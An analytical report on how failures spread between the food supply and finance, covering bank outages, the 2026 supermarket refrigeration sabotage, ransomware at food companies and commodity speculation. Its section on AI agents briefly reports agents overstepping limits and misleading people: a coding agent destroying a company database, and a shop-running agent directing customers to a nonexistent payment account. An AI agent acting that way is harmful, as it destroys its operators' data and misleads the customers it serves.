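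*JPMorgan Chase systems recovering following hourslong nationwide technical outage* (Mack, Casiano and Curto, 2026) reports that JPMorgan's customers had trouble withdrawing money, accessing their accounts and completing transactions for several hours, and that the systems were recovering by that evening. The bank blamed a software bug in a hardware system on its own premises, so the outage was not a cloud company's failure. Customers of other banks also had delays sending money through Zelle, a transfer service that several large banks jointly own, according to *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026). Zelle's operator said its network was working normally.

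JPMorgan's spokesman said it was "not a systemic issue", because other banks had slow transactions only with JPMorgan. He was right by the definition used here, since other banks kept working and the trouble lasted hours. But every payment needs a working bank at both ends, so a bank's failure affects a larger share of payments than its share of accounts. If a bank has 10% of all accounts and people pay one another at random, 19% of payments involve that bank (1 − 0.9²). For a bank with 20% of accounts, the share is 36%.

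The US government and the affected companies say there is no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them. These statements came within days and from the organisations concerned, so they are weaker evidence than the SEC's findings on Knight. Cyberattacks did occur in the same weeks. For example, hackers obtained some of Chase's marketing data on customers, but the bank said this was unrelated to its outage (Boggs, 2026, *Chase Bank customers may be affected after hackers access marketing data*).

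AI seems to have contributed indirectly to at least one of the outages. AI tools had recently helped to find serious security flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and organisations hurried to install patches. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some NSA systems did not restart properly after this patching. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, describes a wider rush to fix flaws that AI has found, in which some patches have caused new failures.

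It is unclear whether this explains JPMorgan's outage. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a newspaper report that Wall Street and NSA sources had told Congress hurried updates caused the outages. The headline overstates the evidence. JPMorgan's public statement mentions a bug but no patch, though a patch could have introduced the bug. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI and agents were not the cause.

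Hurrying can still be the right decision. Suppose an untested patch has a 1% chance of causing an outage, and ten days of testing would cut that to 0.1%. If attackers have a 0.2% chance of getting in on each day that the flaw stays open, waiting adds a risk of about 2%. A bank that regards an outage and a break-in as equally bad should install the patch at once. Waiting is better only if the daily risk of attack is below about 0.09%. These numbers are invented, but AI strengthens the case for hurrying if it helps attackers exploit flaws sooner. Hurrying also creates a risk that no single bank has to consider, because banks that install the same faulty patch on the same day will have outages at the same time.

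### Incidents involving AI agents

None of the four episodes was a failure of an AI agent. The incidents with agents that news outlets reported in 2026 were smaller, and none involved a documented loss or outage at a bank, broker, insurer or exchange.

Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reports the closest case to a financial accident, in which an AI trading agent sent someone $250,000 instead of a small tip. The agent's user is responsible for such mistakes. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) describes a coding agent that destroyed a company's database in nine seconds. A bank that gave a coding agent similar access could lose records just as quickly, and recovering them would depend on having backups that the agent couldn't reach.

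In October 2026, American banks also found unvetted outside AI agents getting into customers' accounts, according to Hale (2026), in *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts*. This fits the British evidence that outside agents were already trying to use bank accounts, but access does not by itself mean that money was lost.

CFi.CN's *监管加紧围堵AI自主代理风险 银行金融稳定承压* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that three US banking regulators have been asking banks whether their AI agents have clear limits, whether anyone can trace the agents' decisions, and how fast the bank could shut them down. It also mentions recent attacks in which criminals used AI agents to break into banks' systems. Those agents may have worked as the criminals intended, so the attacks don't show whether banks' own agents are reliable.

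The lack of a major accident is only weakly reassuring, because so few firms give agents much freedom. Just two of the 105 firms in the full British survey had agents with broad autonomy. Even if each had a 10% chance of a serious accident every year, there would be an 81% chance that neither had one in a given year.

### Why some faults stopped sooner than others

The two trading cases differ most in how they were stopped. In the Flash Crash, the exchange's safeguard triggered automatically at a preset limit, so nobody had to understand what was happening. Knight also had a limit, of $2 million on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but it was not connected to the router. Someone had to watch a screen that did not show the limit, remember what the limit was, and decide to act. At the average speed of that morning, Knight's position would have passed $2 million in less than a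 second. Even an automatic stop set at fifty times that amount would have triggered within a minute.

Hurried repairs can also do harm. Knight's technicians spread the fault to seven more servers because they guessed wrongly about its cause, and the NSA's systems failed after work meant to protect them. The SEC concluded that Knight's staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting a system is often safer than repairing it while it runs, and the advantage would be greater with an AI agent whose behaviour engineers can't trace to a line of code.

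Switching off a system to contain a fault works much better for trading than for payments. A miller who can't trade wheat futures for five seconds, or even an hour, usually loses very little. If a bank switches off its payment system, its customers can't pay for food, which is the harm the bank wanted to prevent. Customers therefore need a second way to pay that doesn't depend on the first, such as cash, a card from another bank or credit from the shop.

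## Incidents in food production and distribution

Even a short fault can spoil a food company's stock, for example by shutting off a supermarket's freezers, whereas a futures exchange can pause for a few seconds with little harm. The largest recent incidents in the food sector were attacks on ordinary software and rule-based controllers. Nobody has documented a serious loss of food caused by an AI agent, although agents have made smaller mistakes with real customers.

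### The refrigeration attack of October 2026

On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, attackers got into the refrigeration controllers of about 700 French shops and made the equipment heat food instead of cooling it. The count comes from *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), a report that CERT-FR, the French government's computer emergency team, published on 9 November. Most of the shops belonged to large chains, including Carrefour, Leclerc, Intermarché, Casino, Metro and Coopérative U. The attackers also hit several small butchers, a slaughterhouse and some cooperative food factories.

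These rival businesses shared a few makes of controller. One controller typically runs all the fridges and freezers in a shop, and most of those involved came from the Danish manufacturer Danfoss. Zorz (2026), in *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets*, also names Copeland and Dixell. None of these controllers is AI. They have web pages that let an engineer check a shop's temperatures without driving there, and many shops had left those pages open to the whole internet. Danfoss said that most of the affected units were either old models that no longer got security updates or newer ones with outdated software. It had phased out one of the old models in 2016 and stopped supporting another in 2021, according to Heaton (2026), in *Who can switch off the equipment your business runs on?*

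The attackers misused the freezers' normal defrost function. Ice builds up on the cold coils inside a freezer, so the controller regularly pauses the cooling and briefly warms the coils to melt it. CERT-FR found that the attackers had changed the defrost settings to high temperatures, which the controllers then applied as designed. Intermarché said that its units stayed at 50°C for six hours, and it threw away all the affected food. The equipment started fires in at least 15 places.

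A full household freezer keeps food frozen for about two days in a power cut if nobody opens the door, and a shop's freezers also stay cold for some time. The attackers cut this time to hours by adding heat. They also changed the alarm settings so that maintenance staff would not notice at once, according to IntelFusions' *France blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket fridge attacks* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the security company Sekoia. A separate thermometer with its own alarm would have been harder to silence.

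Two shops in Alsace lost €270,000 between them, an average of €135,000 each. If all 700 shops had lost that much, the total would have been about €95 million. Shops that tell reporters their losses probably lost more than most, so the true total is likely to be lower. Sekoia's *The Cold Chain on Fire* cites store directors who thought spoiled food and lost trade could cost tens of millions of euros.

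To restore cooling safely, staff had to undo the attackers' settings and remove their access. In its 12 October alert, *Incident de sécurité ciblant les Danfoss série AK-SM et AK-SC* (2026), CERT-FR told operators to disconnect the controllers or restrict access to them. Operators who suspected a break-in were to reset the controller to its factory settings, install any available updates, change the passwords and reconfigure the equipment. Danfoss contacted its French supermarket customers the same day, according to *Danfoss moves to mitigate cyberattack* (Everitt, 2026). Intermarché disconnected another 100 shops from the internet as a precaution.

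Disconnecting the refrigeration controllers from the internet was a much less disruptive remedy than disconnecting a bank's payment system would be. A controller can keep a freezer cold without a connection. The shop loses only its remote monitoring, so an engineer has to visit or rely on staff to read the temperatures.

This was a common-mode failure, since no shop's failure caused another's. Customers could still buy tinned and dry food in the affected shops, or go to another shop for milk and meat. Buying milk and meat elsewhere would have been much harder if the attackers had reached most of the shops in one region.

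### Why a second wave worked

Three weeks later, on the night of 1 to 2 November, attackers did the same thing across Europe. On 2 November, *European countries hit by supermarket freezer cyberattacks* (Cole, 2026) listed five affected countries, *European Refrigerator Controller Redux* (Austin, 2026) listed six, and *Fridge cyberattack hits supermarkets across Europe* (AFP, 2026) reported at least eight. By 9 November the count had risen to at least 11, according to *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026), and a day later Sekoia put it at around a dozen.

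Businesses outside France had been slower to take their controllers off the internet. Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected devices, counted 2,991 reachable Danfoss control panels on 11 October, of which 1,825 were in France. Poireault (2026), in *France*, reports how those numbers changed over the next three days:

| Reachable control panels | 11 October | 14 October | Change |
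|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1,825 | 537 | −71% |
| Other countries | 1,166 | 966 | −17% |
| Total | 2,991 | 1,503 | −50% |

(The article reverses the two figures for other countries, but only the order given here matches the total for 11 October.) The counts show that French operators reacted to the attack much faster than operators elsewhere. They stop more than two weeks before the second wave, so they don't include the number of panels still reachable that night.

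Even in France, operators mostly disconnected panels without updating them. Old and new software versions disappeared from the internet at about the same rate, whereas updates would have raised the share of reachable panels with current software. A shop that reconnects an old controller to restore remote monitoring is as exposed as before. On 11 October, 74% of the reachable panels in France lacked at least one security fix, and the shares were higher in Poland, Romania and Belgium.

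Some models had no update to install. The head of Sabcobel, a Belgian maker and installer of industrial refrigeration, said that a full repair required physical changes to the units as well as new software. Sabcobel had begun securing its customers' equipment after the French attack, but about 10% of its installations were still unprotected on 1 November, and some of those were in shops that the attackers hit. An attacker who can scan the whole internet can find the few units that an installer has not yet secured. Sabcobel's technicians spent that night and the next morning disconnecting units.

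IntelFusions reports that Sekoia had set up decoy controllers to observe attackers, and that during the second wave someone tried and failed to exploit a previously unknown flaw on them. The attempt suggests that some controllers may have been vulnerable even with every available update, which is a good argument for keeping them off the open internet.

Responsibility for the equipment was also divided. Intermarché's owner said Danfoss managed the affected French systems. The group that runs Intermarché in Portugal thought the attackers had got in through an outside company that managed its refrigeration. The Swedish chain Ica said the affected shops had connections outside its central network. A head office can secure its own network and still miss a controller that an installer connected years ago.

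The second wave reached only a small part of each large chain. AFP reports trouble in about 15 of Carrefour's 700 Belgian shops (2%) and in six of the Swedish chain Coop's roughly 800 (less than 1%). Far fewer shops were affected than in the simple model of a shared fault, in which all the shops fail together, because real chains have a mix of controllers and connections.

Whether staff were present also affected the outcome. On the same night, attackers set cold rooms at three sites of the French blood service to 110°C, but staff intervened. In October, many shop managers had discovered the heat only when they arrived on Monday morning.

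### Who carried out the attacks, and whether they used AI

France has formally blamed Iran for the October attack. CERT-FR attributes it to Shahid Kaveh, a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and the French foreign minister confirmed the attribution to the Guards on 9 November. Reuters reported the accusation the same day (Satter and Stargardter, 2026, *French officials blame Iran for refrigerator hacks, vow retaliation*). Iran disputes the accusation, according to *Cyberattaque contre des frigos* (Le Diplomate, 2026).

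CERT-FR gives four main reasons for connecting the attack to the unit: the attackers' computers had also scouted other industrial equipment in ways typical of the unit; the attackers used the unit's usual scanning tool; a news channel linked to the unit publicised the attack on 13 October; and investigators found traces of Farsi on the attackers' systems. The first reason is the strongest, because other hackers could use the same tool and fake the language traces. The unit had also claimed responsibility for a campaign in March and April 2026 whose targets included Israeli refrigeration equipment. The official report does not cover the November wave, which copied the earlier method but could have been someone else's work.

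No account of either wave contains evidence that the attackers used AI. CERT-FR describes scanning tools and scripts, which are simple automation. This doesn't rule AI out, because investigators rarely see how an attacker prepared. But the attackers had little need for AI. Danfoss had issued fixes for three flaws in one of the controllers in March and August 2025, more than a year before the attack. Food & Drink Business also described research by the security company Claroty showing that an attacker could manipulate the cooling while the system kept reporting normal temperatures.

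Defenders have shown that AI could help carry out the next attack. Sekoia's researchers gave a language model the record of the attempted attack on their decoys, and within minutes it confirmed what the unknown flaw allowed. *The Pain in the Cold Chain* (Logan, 2026) reports that in a test by the security company Finite State, AI agents found two of the three known flaws in a Danfoss controller within hours. The company withheld descriptions of the flaws from the agents, but the flaws were already public, so the underlying model may have learned about them in training. Finite State also sells this kind of analysis. Even so, shops need months to update or replace their controllers, and AI that can find flaws within hours will probably make that delay more dangerous.

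### JBS and the price of beef

On Sunday 30 May 2021, the meat company JBS discovered ransomware on its systems. Criminals use ransomware to lock a victim's files, then demand money to unlock them or to keep stolen data private. JBS shut down systems in North America and Australia, and its American beef plants stopped. It reopened most of them on Wednesday and was running normally by Thursday. JBS paid the attackers $11 million after most of its plants were working again. The plants had recovered largely because the attackers had not reached the company's backups.

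The JBS plants failed together because they relied on the same company systems, a common-mode failure within one firm. The failure mattered nationally because JBS handles more than a fifth of American cattle slaughter. The holiday timing limited the disruption, since many plants would have been closed that Monday anyway. Other meat companies also had some spare capacity, and cold stores normally contain several days' worth of frozen beef.

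A November 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, ties the attack to a 25% rise in meat prices. Price data make that hard to believe. USDA estimated that American plants slaughtered 94,000 cattle on Tuesday 1 June, about 27,000 (22%) fewer than a week earlier. If they lost as many again on Wednesday and never made up the difference, the total loss would be about 54,000 cattle, or 2% of a normal month's slaughter of roughly 2.6 million.

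The effect on prices depends on how easily shoppers give up beef. If a 1% rise in price reduces purchases by about 0.75%, which is a typical estimate, then a 2% cut in supply raises the price by about 2.7%. To get a 25% rise from the same cut, shoppers would have to reduce their purchases by only 0.08% for each 1% rise in price. Panic buying could push prices higher for a few days, but the official figures for beef show nothing close to 25% in the weeks after the attack:

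| American beef prices in 2021 | Change |
|---|---|
| Retail, during May, before the attack | +2.3% |
| Wholesale, on 1 June | about +1% |
| Retail, during June | +4.5% |
| Retail, over the 12 months to October | +20.1% |

Even if the attack caused all of June's increase, it would account for less than a fifth of the GAO's 25% figure. Wholesale prices had already been rising steeply for months as restaurants reopened and meat plants struggled to find workers. By late July, wholesale prices were well below their level on the day before the attack. The 25% looks more like the general rise in beef prices during 2021 than the effect of a few days' lost production. A policymaker who accepted it would greatly overestimate the damage from a short stoppage.

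### Dole, UNFI and Fairlife

Dole, one of the world's largest fruit and vegetable companies, suffered a ransomware attack in February 2023 and temporarily shut its North American production plants. The attack affected about half the servers in one of its main divisions. Some shops ran short of packaged salads. These keep for only a week or two, so neither Dole nor the shops could have built up much stock. Shoppers could easily buy loose lettuce or another company's salad instead.

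Dole put its direct costs at $10.5 million, roughly 0.1% of its yearly sales. That figure excludes shops' lost sales and any lettuce that growers had to plough in, so it is a poor measure of the harm to the food supply. As at JBS, a common-mode failure occurred inside one company and spread only slightly beyond it.

The attack on United Natural Foods (UNFI) in June 2025 came closer to a cascade. UNFI is a wholesaler that supplies about 30,000 shops and other sites in North America and is the main distributor for the grocery chain Whole Foods. It found intruders on its network on 5 June and took systems offline, which stopped electronic ordering and disrupted deliveries. Shops whose own systems still worked had empty shelves because UNFI couldn't process their orders.

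UNFI restored its main ordering systems after about ten days and estimated that it had lost $350–400 million in sales, or four to five days' worth at its usual rate of about $87 million a day. It therefore kept roughly half its trade going during the disruption, partly by taking and filling orders by hand. Shops covered some of the gap from their own stock, and those with a second wholesaler could order more from it, but small shops with one supplier and little storage space could do neither.

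Fairlife, an American dairy company owned by Coca-Cola, became another victim in 2026. A stoppage at a dairy affects farmers sooner than one at a slaughterhouse. A farmer can usually feed cattle for a few more days, at some cost, but a dairy farmer has to milk her cows every day, and her tank soon fills up. If a processor stops for too long, the disruption spreads to its farmers, who have to find another buyer or pour milk away. Shoppers have more protection because Fairlife's filtered and heat-treated milk keeps for weeks unopened, much longer than ordinary fresh milk.

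### The solar storm of May 2024

Automated systems in food production can also fail without an attack. On 10 and 11 May 2024, the strongest solar storm in two decades disrupted satellite guidance on American tractors in the middle of the planting season. Some tractors drifted off course, and one group of John Deere dealers in the Midwest advised its customers to turn off the most precise form of guidance.

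That form of guidance relies on a fixed base station, which compares its known position with the one it calculates from satellite signals and sends the difference to nearby tractors as a correction. This works because the signals to the station and the tractor normally pass through similar air. During the storm, electrically charged gas high in the atmosphere became so uneven that the error at the station no longer matched the error at the tractor. The correction, which usually brings a tractor to within a few centimetres of its line, could then steer it off course.

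Faulty rows cause trouble for months, because the farmer may later need to spray or harvest along the same lines. Terry Griffin, an agricultural economist at Kansas State University, told NASA that the affected farms lost an average of about $17,000 each. He did not consider the damage catastrophic.

The storm caused another common-mode failure, without any faulty software. Farmers could wait a day or two or steer by hand, although hand steering was harder with newer planters without the mechanical arms that once marked the next row. According to USDA, farmers had planted 36% of the maize crop by 5 May, 49% by 12 May and 70% by 19 May. Rain also delayed planting that spring, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the storm, but they show that farmers could catch up quickly. The average American maize yield set a record that year. A two-week storm would have been far more serious, because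 late planting reduces the yield.

### Errors by ordering and feeding systems

The biggest documented failure of automated ordering and distribution at a supermarket chain was at Sainsbury's in Britain. The company had invested heavily in automated depots and new stock systems, but goods often didn't reach its shelves. In October 2004 it wrote off £260 million of equipment and software and announced that it would hire 3,000 people to keep the shelves full. The technology was much simpler than an AI agent. Customers could shop elsewhere, and many did, so the failure hurt Sainsbury's more than the national food supply.

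AI agents have made mistakes on a far smaller scale. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs let an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose snacks and drinks, ordered them from a wholesaler and set the prices, while people filled the fridge. The agent told some customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, gave away too many discounts and bought metal cubes that it sold at a loss. Unlike the simulated supply chains, this test used real customers and money. It produced errors that those simulations could not, such as the invented account. But the model behind the agent is now well behind the best available, and the customers were AI researchers who enjoyed testing its limits.

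Fast-food chains have had similar trouble with voice-ordering systems. In a widely shared recording from 2025, a customer at a Taco Bell drive-through asked for 18,000 cups of water, and an employee took over. A person who heard the order could tell at once that it was absurd, but if an AI agent had sent an equally absurd order to a flour mill overnight, the error might have gone much further before anyone noticed.

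In the best-known case on a farm, reported by Swiss newspapers in 2024, hackers locked the computer that recorded data from a Swiss farmer's milking robot and demanded a ransom. The robot kept milking, but the farmer could no longer see the data on a pregnant cow, discovered too late that her calf had died inside her, and had to have the cow put down. The damage was limited to one farm, so this was neither a common-mode failure nor a cascade. The same attack on the manufacturer's central servers could have cut many farmers off from their data at once.

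There is no comparable public record of an AI feeding or irrigation system ruining a herd or a crop. That may be partly because few farms use such systems and partly because nobody investigates when they fail. A farmer who loses a field to faulty watering may blame the valve or the weather. Food production has no body that investigates software errors and publishes the causes, as aviation authorities do for serious accidents.

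### What ransomware counts miss

Ransomware attacks on food and farming companies appear to be increasing. Industry counts give 295 incidents for 2025 and 227 by July 2026. At the same rate, the 2026 total would be about 390 if the count runs to the end of July, or about 450 if it stops at the end of June, at least 30% more than in 2025 in either case.

Such counts depend heavily on websites where criminals name their victims to pressure them. A company that pays quickly may never be listed. A gang that wants to look successful may also list a company it barely harmed. A rise in the count can mean that criminals attacked more companies, that more victims refused to pay, or that the people counting searched more websites.

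The counts also give every incident the same weight. A bakery losing access to its accounts for a day counts as much as an incident at a company that handles a fifth of the country's beef, or an attack on a wholesaler that empties hundreds of shops. Regulators would learn more from how much food each company normally handles, how long it stopped and whether its customers had another supplier, but victims have little reason to publish this information.

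These counts exclude sabotage without a ransom demand, such as the October attack on 700 French shops. The attackers wanted disruption, and they destroyed food on a scale that few ransomware attacks have matched. The counts also exclude accidents, such as the solar storm that disrupted farm machinery across several states in a single weekend.

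## Evidence on the links between food and finance

Failures have spread between food and finance in both directions. Well-stocked shops have closed because they could not take payment, and farm losses have caused banks to fail. Recorded causes include attacks, faulty updates, power cuts, bad weather and falling prices. There is no recorded case of an AI agent spreading a failure from one sector to the other.

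The record of incidents in the food sector is incomplete. *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Food and Agriculture Sector* (Kulkarni, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes 30 incidents between July 2011 and April 2023. It includes only deliberate attacks, so it would have left out an accidental error by an AI agent.

### Full shelves and dead tills

On Friday 2 July 2021, ransom messages appeared on the tills of the Swedish chain Coop. The attackers had found a previously unknown flaw in remote-management software from Kaseya, an American company. Coop did not deal with Kaseya, but its till supplier, Visma Esscom, used the software, according to Truesec's *Coop's business restored within 6 days after Kaseya attack*. Coop closed about 700 of its 800 shops. BusinessLIVE's *Swedish chain closes 800 stores due to worldwide ransomware hit* (2021) reported that the same attack disrupted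 Sweden's state railways and a pharmacy chain.

Customers could not pay with cash either, because the tills had stopped working. Many shops had their own servers, so Visma Esscom had to send technicians to those shops. Truesec, the security firm that Coop called in, automated the reinstallation of more than 700 servers, and over 300 people worked on the recovery at its peak. Shops began to reopen after two days. By Tuesday about 550 were open, many taking payment only through an app, according to The Nomad Today. All were open within six days, but Visma's *Hackerattacken som sänkte detaljhandeln* reports that removing the malicious code and restoring every function took about two more weeks.

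The 2021 annual report of Coop Nord, a regional cooperative, (*Årsredovisning*) reports that its shops closed for two to three days. Coop Nord held goods worth 222 million kronor at the end of the year, or about 25 days of sales, based on the 3,236 million kronor that the goods it sold that year had cost. Tins and flour could be sold after the shops reopened, but perishable food such as milk and strawberries was at risk of spoiling. bakenet.eu's *Coop Sweden* describes shops giving food to charities and inviting customers in for coffee and strawberries to limit the waste.

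Coop Nord's sales averaged 12.2 million kronor a day, so it lost roughly 24 to 37 million kronor in sales, less than 1% of its yearly total. Its sales still grew by 1.3% that year. It claimed compensation from the supplier and raised the matter with its insurer, so the financial sector may have absorbed part of the loss.

The case shows that a shop full of food may be unable to sell it without a working till. Swedish banks and card networks kept working, and shoppers could go to rival chains, so the case doesn't show what happens when a bank or card network fails.

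### When the card fails

Low-income Americans receive federal food benefits, known as SNAP, on a payment card. On 12 October 2013, Xerox, which ran the card system for 17 states, accidentally cut its own power at about 11 a.m. while testing its backup generators. According to the Sun Journal, a Maine newspaper, the power came back but the connection to the states did not. The Washington Examiner's *Xerox* reports that the company restored access late that evening.

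The fallbacks worked unevenly. Shops in Ohio could let customers spend up to $50 through a manual process. Shops in Illinois normally called a backup number to check a customer's balance, but the outage had disabled that too, according to ABC7 New York's *EBT food stamp system restored after outage*.

Some shops in Louisiana kept selling and stored the card transactions until the system returned. About 12,000 of these transactions exceeded the customer's balance. Louisiana DCFS's *DCFS Pursues Disqualification of SNAP Recipients Who Misused Benefits During Outage* explains that the state paid shops only for transactions within the balance. The shops had in effect lent customers money without knowing who could repay it, but if they had refused the cards, families would have gone home without food.

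Exposure to such failures varies widely within a city. In Philadelphia, about 1% of shoppers at one cooperative grocer used the benefit card, compared with roughly 70% at a nearby supermarket, according to WHYY's *Shutdown*. Another outage in August 2022 left more than a million people unable to use their benefits, and officials blamed an outside processor, according to Fox Business' *Nationwide SNAP, EBT outage left millions unable to make payments*.

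Customers cope much better when a payment network fails if they have a second way to pay. On 15 August 2026, a scheduled update caused Mastercard payments to fail across Australia. Commonwealth Bank's other services, including its cash machines, kept working (The Straits Times, *Mastercard payments being declined in Australia, bank says*, 2026). The bank told customers to insert the same card and pay through eftpos, a separate debit network (Xinhua, *Mastercard payments face disruptions in Australia*, 2026). Many could also pay in cash. More than three-quarters of Australians carry some, with a median of about A$65, according to central bank research cited in Dina's *A scheduled update declined Mastercards across Australia* (2026).

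Payment failures often have ordinary causes. A power failure at the payment company Worldpay stopped card sales in British pubs and shops during an England football match, according to *Worldpay outage leaves pubs and shops scrambling for cash during England match* (Ingham, 2026). *Widespread Outages Linked to Outdated Systems* (PYMNTS, 2026) attributes the American outages of November 2026 to ageing technology.

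Most payment failures are short. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Reliability of Retail Payment Services* (2024) reports average availability of at least 99.8% in each quarter, or at most about 4.4 hours of downtime. The news agency AAP reported that the median outage lasted just over two hours for fast transfers and cash machines, and almost eight hours for next-day transfers. The Reserve Bank of Australia (2026) reported that its own clearing and settlement systems for small payments failed for 6 hours and 49 minutes on 27 January 2026. But in July 2022, a fault at the telecoms company Rogers took Canada's debit network offline for most of a day.

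### One faulty update, two kinds of recovery

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Windows. CrowdStrike's software expected 21 inputs but received only 20. Trying to read the missing input, it accessed memory it was not permitted to use, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million machines had already received it. Many could not restart normally, so technicians had to repair them one at a time.

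The best side-by-side evidence on banks and food companies comes from Australia:

| | Banks | Food companies |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in Australia | Relatively minor disruption | Woolworths depots and some supermarket tills failed; ALDI and the wholesaler Metcash reported no direct effect |
| Recovery in Australia | Services back or returning the same day | About 48 hours for the depots, then 3–7 days to clear the backlog |
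| Large US companies affected | Three-quarters of those in banking and health care | 43% of retailers of all kinds |

The banking entries for Australia come from the Australian Banking Association's *Current Technical Outage* (2024). The association is the banks' trade body, so it had good reason to calm customers, and users were reporting trouble at several banks that day. In *CrowdStrike outage*, Britain's regulator, the FCA, also found minimal harm to consumers. It added that some affected firms provided services to other financial firms, which widened the disruption.

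Food supply took longer to recover than payments because food has to be physically moved. A bank can process a day of delayed payments soon after its computers restart, but Woolworths had to pick two days' worth of missed orders and drive them to shops on top of its normal load. *Global IT outage* (Barden, 2024) reports that the company asked for permission to deliver late at night so that shelves would not empty.

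The shops recovered sooner. A Woolworths in central Adelaide closed on the Friday because the queues for its staffed tills had filled the shop, according to InDaily's *Major IT outage affecting airlines, banks and supermarkets* (2024). By Saturday morning, Woolworths was accepting cash and cards, though about a third of the self-checkouts at one shop still showed the error screen, AOL reported. In Britain, cash withdrawals rose sharply on the morning of the outage, according to National Technology News' *Financial firms warned to prepare for tech outages after CrowdStrike chaos*.

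*CrowdStrike Outage Could Cost Fortune 500 Companies $5.4B* (Wodecki, 2024) gives the American shares in the table, using figures from Parametrix (2024), which sells insurance against such outages. Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion at the largest American companies, including $1.15 billion in banking, and thought insurance would cover 10–20% of the total. Insurers would then owe about $0.5–1.1 billion, which the industry could easily absorb.

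An Amazon Web Services outage on 20 October 2025 began in a system meant to prevent outages. The system uses automatic programs to update the internet addresses of Amazon's cloud services. One program was running late and replaced a new list of addresses for an important database with an old one. A second program then deleted the old list as out of date, which left the database with no address. The automation could not repair this, so engineers had to restore the database, which took about three hours. Other Amazon services took around 15 hours to recover fully.

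Customers of Lloyds Bank in Britain and the payment app Venmo in America had trouble using their accounts. The McDonald's app failed too, but this did little harm to the food supply because the restaurants could still take orders at the counter. This was a common-mode failure caused by a supplier that both sectors shared, and the error behind it was not made by a trained model.

### Whether futures traders drove up food prices

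World wheat and maize prices roughly doubled in 2007–08, and the price of rice more than doubled between January and April 2008. Prices jumped again in 2010–11. Economists have argued ever since about how much financial traders were to blame.

Michael Masters, a hedge-fund manager, made the best-known case against commodity index funds to the US Senate in May 2008. These funds hold a fixed basket of futures and replace contracts as they expire. Masters estimated that the money pension funds and other investors held in them had grown from $13 billion in 2003 to $260 billion by March 2008. In his view, these investors pushed up futures prices by buying regardless of price, and millers and shoppers then paid more because merchants base the price of physical grain on futures.

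Scott Irwin and Dwight Sanders, two American agricultural economists, became the leading critics of this argument. They pointed out that index funds buy contracts, not grain, and that every contract has a seller. This is true, but a large buyer may have to offer a higher price to attract sellers. They made a more persuasive point about rice, whose price soared although index funds barely traded it. They also argued that if speculation had raised prices above what supply and demand justified, people would have bought less grain and stocks would have piled up, when in fact stocks were low.

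Data on stocks are weaker evidence against a price bubble than they seem, because people cut back very little when staple food becomes more expensive. If a 10% price rise reduces wheat consumption by only 1%, a bubble of that size would leave about 6 million tonnes of wheat unsold in a year. Estimates of world stocks, which exceeded 100 million tonnes, could easily be wrong by that much.

In a 2010 study for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, Irwin and Sanders also tested whether changes in index funds' positions preceded price changes. They applied a Granger test to the CFTC's weekly data on those positions, checking whether last week's change in positions improved a prediction of this week's price change based on earlier price changes. For the most part it did not. Hamilton and Wu reached a similar result in 2015 for 12 farm commodities.

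These tests can miss a slow, steady effect. Suppose index funds raised the price of wheat by 0.2% every week. After 100 weeks, wheat would cost 22% more. But if the price also moves at random by about 4% in a typical week, the average weekly change over 100 weeks has a margin of error (one standard error) of 0.4 percentage points, twice the size of the effect. Detecting the effect with reasonable confidence would take about 30 years of data. Funds could also have moved prices for a few hours without it showing in weekly data.

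Other studies have found that financial investment affects commodity prices in some ways. Tang and Xiong showed in 2012 that the prices of commodities in the popular indices had begun to move more closely with oil than those of other commodities did. In 2011, Lagi and colleagues at the New England Complex Systems Institute reproduced both price spikes with a model that combined ethanol production with traders who follow trends. But they chose the model's settings to fit the prices and did not observe what traders bought, so the good fit is weak evidence about the cause.

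Visible events explain much of both spikes. Martin and Anderson estimated that government measures to shield their own consumers, such as export restrictions, accounted for 45% of the rise in rice prices and almost 30% of the rise in wheat prices in the first spike. In 2010, Russia lost more than a third of its grain harvest to drought and banned exports. The evidence now favours Irwin and Sanders on the main question, since nobody has shown that index funds caused the large, lasting price rises. It does not rule out that speculation raised the peaks for days or weeks.

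Finance can hurt farmers even when it doesn't raise food prices, and there is better evidence for this than for an effect on prices. Cheng, Kirilenko and Xiong found that in the 2008 financial crisis, funds and other financial traders sold farm futures as fear spread in the stock market. Farmers and merchants who had sold futures as a hedge bought them back, which left them with more of the price risk when markets were most turbulent.

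### Automated trading in farm futures

Regulators' data show less automation in farm futures than in other futures. In a 2015 paper, CFTC economists Haynes and Roberts used exchange labels that record whether a person or a program entered each order. Between late 2012 and late 2014, at least one side was automated in about 38% of trading in farm products, compared with almost 80% in currencies. Programs therefore did between 19% and 38% of all farm buying and selling. The low figure assumes they never traded with each other, and the high figure assumes they traded only with each other. The automated share has grown since then.

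The label covers both trained models and simple programs that split a large order into small ones, so it can't be used to measure how much AI operates in grain markets.

Farm commodity prices have crashed suddenly, but no official public account of these crashes is as detailed as that of the 2010 Flash Crash. On 1 March 2011, cocoa futures in New York fell by about 12% in less than a minute and then largely recovered. Traders suspected automated selling. In early 2016, American cattle ranchers complained to CME Group that fast trading had made cattle futures too erratic for hedging, and the exchange shortened trading hours. Falling cattle prices and thin trading could also have caused the swings.

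Exchanges limit how far grain futures prices can move in a day. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Chicago wheat futures rose by the daily limit several days in a row. The limit slowed the rise, but once the price reached it, almost nobody would sell, so millers who needed a hedge could not get one.

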